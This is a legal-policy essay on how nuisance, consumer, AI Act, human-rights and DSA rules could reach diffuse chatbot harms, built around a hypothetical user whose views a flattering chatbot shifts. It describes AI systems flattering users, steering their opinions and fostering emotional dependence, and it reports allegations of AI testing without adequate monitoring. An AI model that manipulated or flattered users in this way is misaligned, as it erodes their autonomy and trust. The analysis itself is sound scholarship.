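The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI developed and tested powerful AI models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and misled the public about its precautions. The state relies on its unfair competition law and on a statute that lets public authorities sue to end a nuisance. It argues that unsafe testing threatens everyone who depends on internet-connected computers, and that the public should not have to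 pay to protect itself.

California's claim resembles a traditional nuisance more closely than Florida's theory of cognitive decline does. A company that carelessly stored explosives beside a town would endanger people who had never bought anything from it. California likewise alleges a danger to people who may never have used ChatGPT, and OpenAI controlled the testing. The suit could therefore succeed without helping anyone who wants to sue over lost skills or changed beliefs.

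### Whether nuisance would have any limits

Almost any popular product does some harm, and most harm costs public services money. Sugary drinks contribute to diabetes, and people with diabetes need hospital care. If a burden on hospitals is enough to turn private illnesses into a public nuisance, a state could sue drinks companies, breweries and fast-food chains as well. Oklahoma's Supreme Court had this kind of unlimited liability in mind when it rejected the opioid claim.

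AI makes the worry more pressing because it affects so many activities. Suppose a state had sued calculator manufacturers in 1980 because pupils were forgetting long division. Few people today would want the state to have won, even though it could have shown that millions of people were affected, that schools had to change their teaching and that the manufacturers knew what calculators did.

The requirement that an interference be unreasonable is the main protection against such claims. Calculators were useful, and their makers did not hide what they did. But before Meta's nuisance trial, a jury had found that the company misled the public 75,000 times. Judge Biedscheid treated those violations as evidence that Meta's conduct was unreasonable. He also held that the state had proved this in other ways, so a judge who followed his reasoning might not need a finding of deception.

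Limits on the remedy also provide some protection. Biedscheid awarded about 15% of the $3.7 billion New Mexico wanted, refused to award money for new buildings and tried to keep Meta's platforms competitive. These limits matter less to a company that believes it should never have been liable, and they depend heavily on the judge, since a different one might have allowed the full fifteen years.

Nuisance suits also face a democratic objection. Attorneys general choose which companies to sue, and a judge hears evidence about those companies and then makes rules that affect a whole state. A legislature can consult more widely and regulate all competitors at once. Supporters of the suits can answer that legislatures often act late and that a lawsuit can uncover internal documents lawmakers never saw. New Mexico, for example, used Meta's own research on teenagers and compulsive use. Access to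 such documents is a good reason to let a court establish what a company knew, but a weaker reason to let it set rules for an industry.

Public nuisance has credible limits when it applies to a company that knowingly creates a serious danger and conceals it. Its limits are far weaker when people choose a useful product with a fair idea of its effects and gradually become worse at something. A state that brought the second kind of case would need to explain why the same theory would not make calculator manufacturers liable for weakening people's mental arithmetic.

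### Which losses are harms to health

Lead poisoning shows that a loss of mental ability can be a harm to health. Doctors can measure the lead in a child's blood, and children exposed to more of it tend to do worse on intelligence tests, often for years afterwards. So Florida's theory is not absurd, but it needs much better evidence.

To find a comparable effect from AI, researchers would have to test a broad range of mental abilities, not only those used in tasks that people had handed to AI. A lasting, general decline in memory and reasoning would be a harm to health. If people had become worse only at those tasks, "deskilling" would be the better word.

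Clinicians already treat self-harm, eating disorders, delusions and compulsive use that ruins someone's sleep, so states do not have to persuade a judge that these are health problems. States still have to prove that AI contributed to them. By contrast, a chatbot whose ordinary flattery makes users less willing to apologise may harm their friendships without making anyone ill.

When doctors lose skill, their patients' health suffers. If overreliance on AI caused doctors to miss more cancers, a state could describe those cancers as a public health problem without having to argue that the doctors themselves were ill. New Mexico's 1940 ruling on unskilled medicine is a distant and imperfect precedent, because these doctors would be qualified and practising lawfully. The state would also have to explain why the supplier of the AI tool was responsible rather than the hospitals that chose it.

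Students who learn less have suffered an educational loss. Calling that loss a health problem adds little and invites the objections that Florida faces. In a state with a law like New Mexico's, the Attorney General could instead argue that the loss injures public "welfare", or that it interferes with schools by forcing teachers to repeat work and supervise more exams. Both arguments would still stretch the law, but neither would depend on a student having a medical condition.

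A change in belief harms health only if it leads to illness. If chatbots persuaded many parents to refuse a measles vaccine and an outbreak followed, the state could sue over the measles. Public health would not give it grounds to sue over people becoming worse informed about history or more alike in their political opinions.

Loss of influence over institutions is even further from health. It might count as a health harm under the World Health Organization's constitution, which defines health as complete physical, mental and social well-being. But a definition that broad would also count a council's decision to ignore residents' objections to a new road as harm to their health.

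## Rules against manipulation and rights over one's own mind

Someone whose opinions have shifted but who has not fallen ill cannot claim damage to health. Two other protected interests might cover the shift. Consumer law protects people's freedom to choose when they deal with businesses. Human rights law protects the mind through rights such as freedom of thought and mental integrity.

Suppose Marta, a healthy 40-year-old with a job and plenty of friends, talks to a free chatbot most evenings for a year. It tells her that her questions are unusually perceptive and agrees with nearly everything she says about politics. Over the year, her support for higher defence spending rises from 55 to 60 on a 100-point scale. She has bought nothing, and no doctor would find anything wrong with her. Suppose the flattery caused the change, although this would be hard to prove.

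### The American test for unfair practices

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair business practices without waiting for a victim to sue. Since 1994, a federal statute has allowed the FTC to treat a practice as unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

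In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the FTC said that substantial injury usually means losing money, although unjustified risks to health or safety can also count. Emotional effects "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair". A small loss to each of many people can be substantial. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeal court applied this principle to a website that let fraudsters write cheques on other people's accounts, and it considered the time and trouble it took victims to get their money back.

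The test therefore works well when a company overcharges ten million customers by fifty cents each. It does not help Marta, because small losses add up to a substantial injury only if they are of a kind the test recognises, and a million people whose views on defence have each moved by five points have lost no money. The FTC could not fill this gap by arguing that flattery is bad for democracy, because the statute does not let it rely mainly on public policy.

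The other two parts of the test are easier to meet. Marta could have closed the app, so the company would say she could have avoided any injury. But the FTC wrote in 1980 that it wanted to stop sellers from exploiting obstacles to free decisions. Flattery may be such an obstacle because a person who enjoys it has little reason to be suspicious. A warning label might not solve this, since in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, telling people that an AI had written a reply did not weaken the reply's influence.

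The practice in question is the flattery, so the fair way to measure its benefits is to compare the chatbot with the same chatbot without flattery. The company would point out that the chatbot is free and useful, but on this comparison the benefit may be little more than Marta's enjoyment. Her case fails because she suffered no substantial injury. It would be much stronger if the chatbot had flattered her into putting her savings into a bad investment.

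### Distorting a consumer's decision in the EU

EU consumer law does not require an injury. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence (the skill and care consumers can reasonably expect of an honest trader) and materially distorts the average consumer's economic behaviour, or is likely to. The authorities do not have to prove that anyone's behaviour changed. The average consumer is reasonably well informed and observant, but the EU's Court of Justice accepted in *Compass Banca* (2024) that cognitive biases may impair such a person's decisions. Marta's weakness for compliments would not put her outside the directive's protection.

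The distortion must be capable of leading to a "transactional decision" that the consumer would not otherwise have made. A transactional decision is usually a decision to buy, pay for or keep something, but the Court of Justice has included closely related decisions, such as the decision to enter a shop. The European Commission, the EU's executive, also includes a decision to keep using an online service.

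On that reading, the directive could apply to Marta even though she never bought anything. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery can bring people back to a chatbot. If flattery kept Marta chatting for an extra half-hour on five evenings a week, it took up about 130 hours of her year.

But this would protect her time, not her opinions. Her view of defence spending is not economic behaviour, so if a regulator made the company reduce the flattery, any benefit to her political judgement would be incidental. The directive probably wouldn't apply to a chatbot that changed her politics without affecting how much she used it.

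Even the claim about time is uncertain, because there is no accepted professional standard for how often a chatbot should disagree with people. A regulator would have a better argument if the company's own tests had shown that a less flattering version was just as useful.

Brazil's consumer code has a similar limit. It forbids suppliers from exploiting a consumer's weakness or ignorance, including weakness due to age, health, knowledge or social condition, but only when they do so to foist goods or services on the consumer.

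### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the 2005 directive with a regulation called the Digital Fairness Act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have not yet taken positions on it. If they adopt it as drafted, it will apply twelve months after it enters into force, and the Commission will be able to fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for certain infringements, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

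The proposal would put the broad reading of "transactional decision" into the law itself. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that continuing to use a service would explicitly count under Article 3(3). A company could no longer argue that Marta had made no relevant decision because she never paid.

Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers" or to "otherwise materially distort" their economic behaviour. The word "otherwise" suggests that Article 10 treats manipulation as one way of distorting economic behaviour, so it probably would not protect Marta's political opinions. A court would also have to decide whether a chatbot's compliments are part of its interface or simply what it says. EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, had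 asked the Commission to cover harms beyond immediate economic loss.

Article 17 deals with features that encourage compulsive or excessive use. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that this proposal and a separate one on children are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) says companies would have to let users turn off any feature designed to encourage compulsive use, or that the company could reasonably have foreseen would encourage it. Article 17 covers autoplay, endless scrolling and some interactions with AI. Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026) reports that a draft leaked shortly before publication included AI systems that prolong conversations by simulating a personal relationship.

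An off switch would help Marta only if she noticed the flattery and wanted it to stop. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at EDRi, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that the proposal leaves people to protect themselves against features that companies deliberately test and profit from. The Commission considered making companies turn such features off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Of those who told the Commission they wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred that users have to opt in.

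ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, makes the opposite complaint. Its head of European technology policy, Patrick Grady, argues that the Commission has no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction, and that "compulsive" or "excessive" use could also describe books and television. The first objection is weaker than it may seem, because consumer law protects people from being tricked into a purchase and has never required a diagnosis. The point about books is a good one. Marta might spend just as many evenings reading a novelist she loved, so Article 17 needs some way to distinguish a service that people use a lot from one that keeps them there against their own wishes.

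The proposal would also change the test for vulnerable consumers, whose perspective authorities can use instead of the average consumer's. The directive lists infirmity, age and credulity, and the proposal would add a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the person's judgement. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that someone's situation can make them vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal fears that requiring the circumstance to be grave will exclude ordinary loneliness or exhaustion, which companies can detect and exploit. Marta would not qualify under either reading, because she is neither lonely nor in trouble.

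### Rules on emotional dependence

The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would give children stronger protection. Article 14 would require providers of chatbots that minors can use to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) gives the example of a companion that tells a lonely child it missed them, promises always to be there and encourages them to come back whenever they feel misunderstood. Over time, the child may rely on the companion instead of other people.

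The rule could therefore address a gradual harm before anyone could show an injury. If Marta were 14, a regulator could ask whether the chatbot's design was likely to make her dependent on it. The regulator would still have to distinguish dependence from ordinary attachment, which Roeingh considers the hardest part of the proposal. If she adopted the chatbot's views without becoming dependent on it, Article 14 would not apply.

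The proposal would also stop these chatbots from reusing what a minor told them in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. That would make it harder to tailor flattery over time. But Roeingh points out that Article 14 does not expressly address model training, which can produce agreeable, humanlike replies.

China's internet regulator proposed a more direct rule in December 2025, in draft measures on AI services that imitate human personalities and engage users emotionally. The draft barred providers from making psychological control or addiction a design goal, and required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. A provider could violate the ban on design goals without injuring any user, so Marta's good health would not matter. The goal would be hard to prove, however. A company that trained its chatbot on users' ratings might end up with one that flatters them without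 having planned to control anyone.

### Article 5 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act already prohibits some manipulation, and its prohibition is not limited to consumers or purchases. Article 5(1)(a) has applied since February 2025. The Commission explained how it interprets the article in EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act, which do not bind the courts. It identifies four conditions, all of which a regulator must establish:

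1. A company places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and so cause them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
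4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Marta's chatbot clearly meets the first condition, but whether it meets the second is arguable. The compliments are neither subliminal nor necessarily false, so to find the second condition met, a regulator would have to call them purposefully manipulative. The European Commission defines purposefully manipulative techniques as those designed to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, or that objectively aim to do so, typically by exploiting biases or psychological weaknesses. The Commission accepts that a system might learn such techniques from its training data or from human feedback, so no human needs to have intended the manipulation. But it would not treat a technique as purposeful if the manipulation is incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions against significant harm.

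Marta's case fails on the third condition. The Commission includes the formation of opinions and beliefs when it discusses impaired decision-making, which helps her. But the Act still requires a decision, and she has made none about defence. She did decide to keep chatting, but it is hard to show that flattery seriously impaired her ability to make that choice. The Commission also excludes minor influence and "lawful persuasion", and a shift of five points in a year looks minor.

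If the chatbot had persuaded her to vote for a different party, she would have made a decision, but she would still have to meet the fourth condition.

### Harm that accumulates

The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm as the main kinds that Article 5(1)(a) covers, and says that wider social harm may compound them. It recognises that psychological harm can build up over time and may not be obvious at first. One of its examples is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may eventually contribute to suicidal behaviour. A regulator can act before such harm occurs if significant harm is reasonably likely.

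When deciding whether harm is significant, regulators may consider its severity and duration, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, whether they can recover, and the cumulative effect of several actions. These factors seem promising for diffuse harms, but the Commission adds that "the individual effects should be always material and significant in each case".

Suppose a companion app has a million users and, over a year of conversations that each look harmless, pushes 200 of them into severe depression. Article 5 could apply, because the harm has accumulated within each of those 200 people until it is significant. Now suppose the app makes nobody ill but shifts every user's political opinions by five points. This effect accumulates across people, and no individual suffers a significant harm. The number of people affected can make a serious harm worse, but it cannot make many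 slight effects count as a serious harm.

A regulator who wanted a broader interpretation could cite another passage, in which the Commission recommends considering "systemic, indirect adverse impacts". But a case based only on such impacts would be hard to reconcile with the requirement about individual effects. Akbulut and colleagues deliberately measured effects that fell short of significant harm, partly because low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society.

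Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems from exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It does not require a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, so a regulator would not need to prove that flattery is one. The system must still materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the distortion must also go beyond lawful persuasion.

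Marta has none of the listed vulnerabilities, so her claim fails whether or not she was harmed. Even if she had just lost her husband and had nobody else to talk to, her claim would be doubtful. The Act's preamble gives extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority as examples of a specific social or economic situation, and grief seems rather different from both.

Breaking Article 5 can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes enforcement as highly fragmented. Large fines are one reason to keep the prohibition narrow, since companies need to know in advance what they may not do. Boine (2025) argues in *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions* that the ban is too narrow because EU lawmakers relied on mistaken assumptions about human rationality and free will.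 If people's choices often depend on influences they do not notice, a rule that applies only when an otherwise rational decision is obviously disrupted will miss much manipulation.

### Freedom of thought

Human rights law focuses on the person's mind rather than on a transaction or an injury. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, guarantees freedom of thought, conscience and religion. It also prohibits coercion that would impair someone's freedom to have or adopt a belief. Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights contains a similar guarantee. Under both treaties, states may restrict how people manifest their religion or beliefs, such as by worshipping in public, but the freedom to think and believe is absolute, so a government cannot justify violating it by citing a greater benefit.

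Most cases under these articles concern religion, and judges have said little about what would violate freedom of thought on its own. The most useful European decisions for a case about manipulation concern attempts to convert people. In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights considered the conviction of a Jehovah's Witness who had discussed religion with a woman in her home. The court held that Greece had violated his freedom of religion because the Greek courts had not shown that he used improper means. It accepted that states could act against "improper proselytism", which might include brainwashing or pressuring people in distress.

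Five years later, in *Larissis v. Greece*, the court upheld air force officers' convictions for trying to convert men under their command, but not their convictions for approaching civilians. A junior airman might find it hard to end a conversation with a superior, whereas a civilian could walk away. Marta is closer to the civilian in this respect, because the chatbot has no authority over her and she can close the app whenever she likes.

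Susie Alegre, a human rights lawyer, argues in *Freedom to Think* (2022) that freedom of thought includes the rights not to have one's thoughts manipulated, to keep them private, and not to be punished for them. In a 2021 report to the UN General Assembly, Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's expert on freedom of religion or belief, similarly listed freedom from the impermissible alteration of one's thoughts among the right's possible attributes. Alegre's argument has some merit because the right would mean little if it covered only governments that tried to force people to change their minds, when a company that can quietly steer someone's thinking has less need to use force.

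The difficulty is the word "impermissible". Marta's claim fails under Article 18 as it stands because nobody coerced her. Even under Alegre's broader interpretation, she would have to show that the chatbot manipulated her and did not merely please and persuade her.

### Mental integrity and Chile's neurorights

Article 3 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to respect for their physical and mental integrity. Its more detailed provisions, such as the requirement of informed consent to treatment, concern medicine and biology. The European Court of Human Rights also protects psychological integrity, as part of the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Unlike freedom of thought, the right to private life is not absolute, so judges can weigh it against other people's rights.

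In *Crimes Against Minds* (2014), the legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel observe that the law protects people's bodies much more thoroughly than their minds, and propose a right to mental self-determination. If a stranger stroked Marta's arm without permission, that could be unlawful even if it left no mark. But a company that changes her opinions without her knowledge may have done nothing unlawful unless she can show some further loss.

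But Bublitz and Merkel also distinguish direct interventions in the brain, such as drugs or electrical stimulation, from indirect ones, which people perceive through their senses and process in their minds. They think direct interventions are generally more objectionable, because people have less control over their effects. A chatbot's compliments are indirect because Marta reads them, and she could, at least in principle, dismiss them. Their theory therefore helps her less than their paper's title might suggest, unless she can show that the flattery bypassed her control in some unusual way.

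Nita Farahany, a legal scholar at Duke University, proposes a right to "cognitive liberty" in *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023). It would combine mental privacy, freedom of thought and self-determination, largely by reinterpreting existing human rights. Farahany and the wider movement for "neurorights" focus much of their attention on devices that record or alter brain activity.

Chile has gone furthest in writing such ideas into law. In 2021 it amended its constitution to require that scientific and technological development respect people's physical and mental integrity, and to give special protection to brain activity and information derived from it. Two years later, Chile's Supreme Court ruled for Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment. He had bought a headset that recorded his brain's electrical signals, and he objected to how its American manufacturer, Emotiv,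 stored and used the data. The court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the authorities to examine the device.

The ruling shows that an individual can use a constitutional right against a private company without first suffering a financial loss or an illness. It is much less relevant to manipulation, because Girardi complained about information taken from his brain, not influence over his thoughts. Marta's chatbot recorded only the words she typed. In Chile she could still rely on the general protection of mental integrity, but she would have to show that the company had acted unlawfully or arbitrarily and had at least threatened that integrity. A slight change of opinion would be weak evidence of this.

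In 2023, Brazilian senators introduced a constitutional amendment to add mental integrity and algorithmic transparency to the country's list of fundamental rights.

### The case against extending these rights

Outside cases like Girardi's, human rights mainly bind states. The EU's Charter applies to EU institutions and to member states when they implement EU law. A claim before the European Court of Human Rights must be against a government, so Marta could not bring one against the chatbot's maker.

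This obstacle is only partial, because states sometimes have a duty to protect people from each other. In *X and Y v. the Netherlands* (1985), the court found a violation of the right to private life because Dutch law provided no effective criminal remedy for a girl with a mental disability whom a private individual had sexually abused. Marta could similarly argue that her government should have regulated flattering chatbots. But the facts of that case were extremely serious, and hers would probably fail because the court generally requires an interference with private life to reach a certain level of severity.

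A harder problem is that "mental integrity" is vague. If it means freedom from mental illness, it adds little to existing protection for health. If it means freedom from any unwanted influence on one's thoughts, sermons, advertisements and election campaigns could violate it. The problem is worse for freedom of thought because that right is absolute. A judge who decided that flattery violated it could not excuse the flattery even if it was mild or the user enjoyed it, so the right can remain absolute only if it covers very little.

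Supporters of a broader right therefore need a workable line between manipulation and persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues draw it by asking whether someone deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, or instead offers facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. This works well for clear cases, such as a chatbot that invents a deadline (manipulation) or one that presents accurate figures on both sides (persuasion). Marta's chatbot is harder to classify. Its compliments are not reasons for higher defence spending, but some of what it told her about defence may have been accurate, and perhaps nobody intended to weaken her judgement.

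Other possible tests have the same problem. Concealment would count against the chatbot if Marta did not realise that it praised everyone, but a good salesman does not tell his customers that he compliments them all either. Exploiting an emotional need would also count against it, but friends, teachers and politicians all know that people listen more readily to someone who seems to like them. A friend who agreed with Marta every evening for a year might change her opinion just as much, and few people would want a court to hear a case about that.

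There are good reasons to treat the company differently from the friend. The company may influence millions of people at once, profit from keeping their attention and be able to test which compliments work best. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue in *Digital Fairness Act* that business models that depend on engagement predictably lead to manipulative design, and that companies have far more power and information than their users. These are reasons to regulate what companies do, but they do not show that the company violated Marta's mind in a way that her friend would not have by doing the same thing.

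A right to mental integrity may therefore be more useful to legislators than to Marta. The Commission already bases Article 5 of the AI Act partly on the Charter's right to human dignity, which it understands to include individual autonomy. If the EU removed that article's requirement of significant harm, companies would probably object that the new rule restricted their freedom of expression and freedom to conduct a business. The EU could weigh a right to mental integrity against those freedoms, provided the new rule specified which techniques it prohibited.

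## Democracy and the information environment as public interests

Marta, whose chatbot flattered her into slightly different views on defence, has no good legal claim of her own. But if the same chatbot moved a million voters in one direction just before an election, people who never used it would have to live under the resulting government. The law already protects free elections as a shared good, and it also protects accurate and varied public information, though much less directly.

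### The right to free elections

Article 3 of Protocol No. 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights requires states to hold elections that ensure "the free expression of the opinion of the people" in choosing a legislature. In most violations, the state stopped someone from voting or standing for office, broke its own electoral law, or offered no fair way to challenge a result.

Three British MPs, Ben Bradshaw, Caroline Lucas and Alyn Smith, tried to extend this right to foreign disinformation in *Case of Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2025). They relied on two parliamentary reports about Russian interference. The government had said that Russian actors almost certainly tried to interfere in the 2019 general election by spreading leaked documents online. The MPs complained that it had not investigated properly or put adequate laws in place. For example, online political advertisements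 did not have to show who had paid for them.

The government replied that people vote as they do for many reasons, so a false post was unlikely to change anyone's vote. It added that nobody had shown that Russia had affected a result. The MPs answered that the government could hardly rely on a lack of evidence when their complaint was that it had failed to look for any.

*Disinformation, foreign interference and the right to free elections before the ECtHR* notes that the European Court of Human Rights accepted for the first time that foreign disinformation can engage the right to free elections. A state may have to protect its elections if there is a real risk that a hostile state's interference will impair the "very essence" of voters' rights. The court refused to create a separate duty to investigate, but if a state flagrantly ignored credible allegations and so could not protect its voters,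 that could count against it.

The court still ruled unanimously against the MPs. It found shortcomings in the government's first response, but two parliamentary committees had investigated thoroughly, and Parliament had since passed three relevant laws. One of them requires online campaign material to name its promoter. The court gave the UK wide discretion because countries do not agree on what works against disinformation, and because measures against it can turn into censorship. The court had previously condemned Russia for making organisations and media outlets label themselves "foreign agents". De Naeyer (2026) reports in *The Bradshaw Show* that the court later refused to refer the case to its Grand Chamber, which made the judgment final.

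The court accepted that it may be impossible to tell how far an influence campaign changed an election, and held that states may act anyway. A government therefore does not need to show how many votes a chatbot changed before it takes precautions, which eases a common difficulty with diffuse harms. But the same uncertainty made it harder for the MPs to show that the UK's precautions were inadequate.

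The court said that the right to free elections extends to how political information circulates before a vote. But a state violates the right only through failures grave enough to impair its essence, so it falls well short of guaranteeing that voters will receive accurate information. *Foreign Interference and the Future of Free Elections* (2025), by Leigh Day, the law firm that represented the MPs, describes the judgment more broadly, as requiring protection of the "entire information environment" around elections.

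The case also concerned a hostile state. In a separate opinion, Judge András Jakab raised the problem that Russian agents could publish thousands of false articles to get chatbots to repeat them to voters. He thought states should make chatbot providers take special precautions, although he accepted that the right does not directly require any particular measure. *Bradshaw* would be much less helpful if a chatbot's political answers were skewed only because of how its maker had trained it. De Naeyer points out that the case also leaves open what happens when a country's own politicians spread the disinformation.

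The right protects elections to a legislature but not to an executive office, as the court held in a Romanian case about an annulled presidential election. Like other Convention rights, it gives voters no claim against a company such as OpenAI.

### What the largest online services must assess

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, puts duties on companies instead. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of the population. Under Article 34, these companies must assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year. A systemic risk is a risk of large-scale effects on society, and the article lists four groups:

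- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including media pluralism and consumer protection;
- negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes" or on public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, or people's physical and mental well-being.

Companies must consider how their recommendation algorithms, advertising and moderation contribute to these risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, such as changing an algorithm. Independent auditors check their compliance every year, and the companies publish the results. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes these documents as lengthy, legalistic and often hard to understand.

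The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In May 2026 it fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million, then the largest fine under the DSA, for failing to properly assess the risk of illegal products on its site (Loyens & Loeff, *The Commission takes the lead*). On 3 December it preliminarily found that Meta had not adequately assessed or reduced the risk of scam advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta can still contest these findings.

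The Commission has been slower to reach decisions about elections. It opened a case against TikTok in December 2024 over that year's Romanian presidential election, and Hodea (2026) reported in October 2026, in *TikTok riscă o amendă de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri*, that the company still risked a fine. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for breaking transparency rules, as Pingen (2026) explains in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. One of those breaches matters for elections, because X's poor advertising archive made it harder for researchers to look for threats.

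This record may reflect the subject's difficulty. An inspector can buy a toy from Temu and test whether it is dangerous, but no comparable test shows whether an algorithm has damaged "civic discourse", which the DSA does not define. The Commission's 2024 election guidelines recommend practical steps, such as basing AI answers about voting on official sources and warning users about errors. These steps are easier to check than the health of public debate, but the guidelines are not binding.

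### ChatGPT becomes a very large search engine

*EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026) reports that the Commission brought ChatGPT under the DSA's strictest rules on 31 August 2026, making it the first AI chatbot to fall under the law. The Commission classified it as a very large online search engine. Its search function had about 159 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for that category. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so nobody can yet judge how well the rules work for a chatbot.

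It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the DSA covers. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can search the web but often answers without doing so. If a voter asks which parties support a wealth tax and ChatGPT looks up their manifestos, the DSA clearly applies. But if the voter spends an hour discussing the tax and ChatGPT never searches, OpenAI might argue that the conversation is outside the designation.

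Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the chat function may be one of the "related systems" whose risks Article 34 covers. That reading makes practical sense, since a user moves between the two functions in a single conversation and may not notice the difference. The Commission has not settled whether the chat function is covered.

The designation will also let researchers vetted by the authorities request internal data from OpenAI to study systemic risks, and let other researchers use data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using the same law to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Similar research on ChatGPT could test whether it sends most readers to the same few publishers, which would be evidence of convergence.

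The DSA can cover a chatbot inside a large platform even if the chatbot has not been designated separately. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, an AI chatbot, to its platform, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. The DSA would not impose these duties on a stand-alone chatbot with 40 million users in the EU, even if all of them relied on it for political news.

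### The AI Act's duties for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models that power chatbots and many other products. These rules apply to the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market, however many people use any one chatbot.

The Act defines systemic risk more narrowly than the DSA. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because they harm, or could foreseeably harm, people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the security of the public, or "the society as a whole". And it must be able to spread widely through the products and services built on a model.

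The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can also designate models trained with less computation. Article 55 requires providers of both groups of models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Meta refused to sign the Code but must still comply with the Act.

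The Code describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. It mentions long conversations in which people cannot reasonably detect the influence, and warns that this could undermine democracy. A provider would have to consider, for example, whether a political party could use its model to run a million deceptive conversations with voters. Hackenburg and colleagues tested something similar when they told chatbots to argue about politics.

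Other diffuse harms fit the Code's four risks less well. Ordinary flattery may shift opinions without any strategy behind it. Deskilling is not one of the four, and "loss of control" would not cover it, because in the Code that term means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. A benefits agency might be able to switch off its AI system at any time but no longer have staff who know how to assess a claim. Providers must also look for other systemic risks. The Code's examples include risks to democratic processes and public mental health, but each must still meet the Act's definition.

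The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a provider to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained these enforcement powers only in August 2026. The Temu case took nineteen months from the opening of formal proceedings to a fine. At that pace, even a case opened on the first possible day would not end until early 2028.

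### Whether lawful effects escape EU law

Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) thinks these laws miss an important class of harms. In the board's *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), its adviser Heidi Lund argues that EU rules mainly address illegal content, technical failures and harm to identifiable individuals. Lawful AI systems can have effects that are trivial for each user but important when millions of people use them for years. Lund divides these effects into risks to the information people receive, how they interpret it and what they do.

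Lund compares the current regulation of AI with the early regulation of chemicals. EU law once dealt with dangerous substances individually, and lawmakers later realised that people were exposed to many at once. The comparison suits AI because a person may use one chatbot for work, another for companionship and a recommendation algorithm for news, each of which could be harmless alone.

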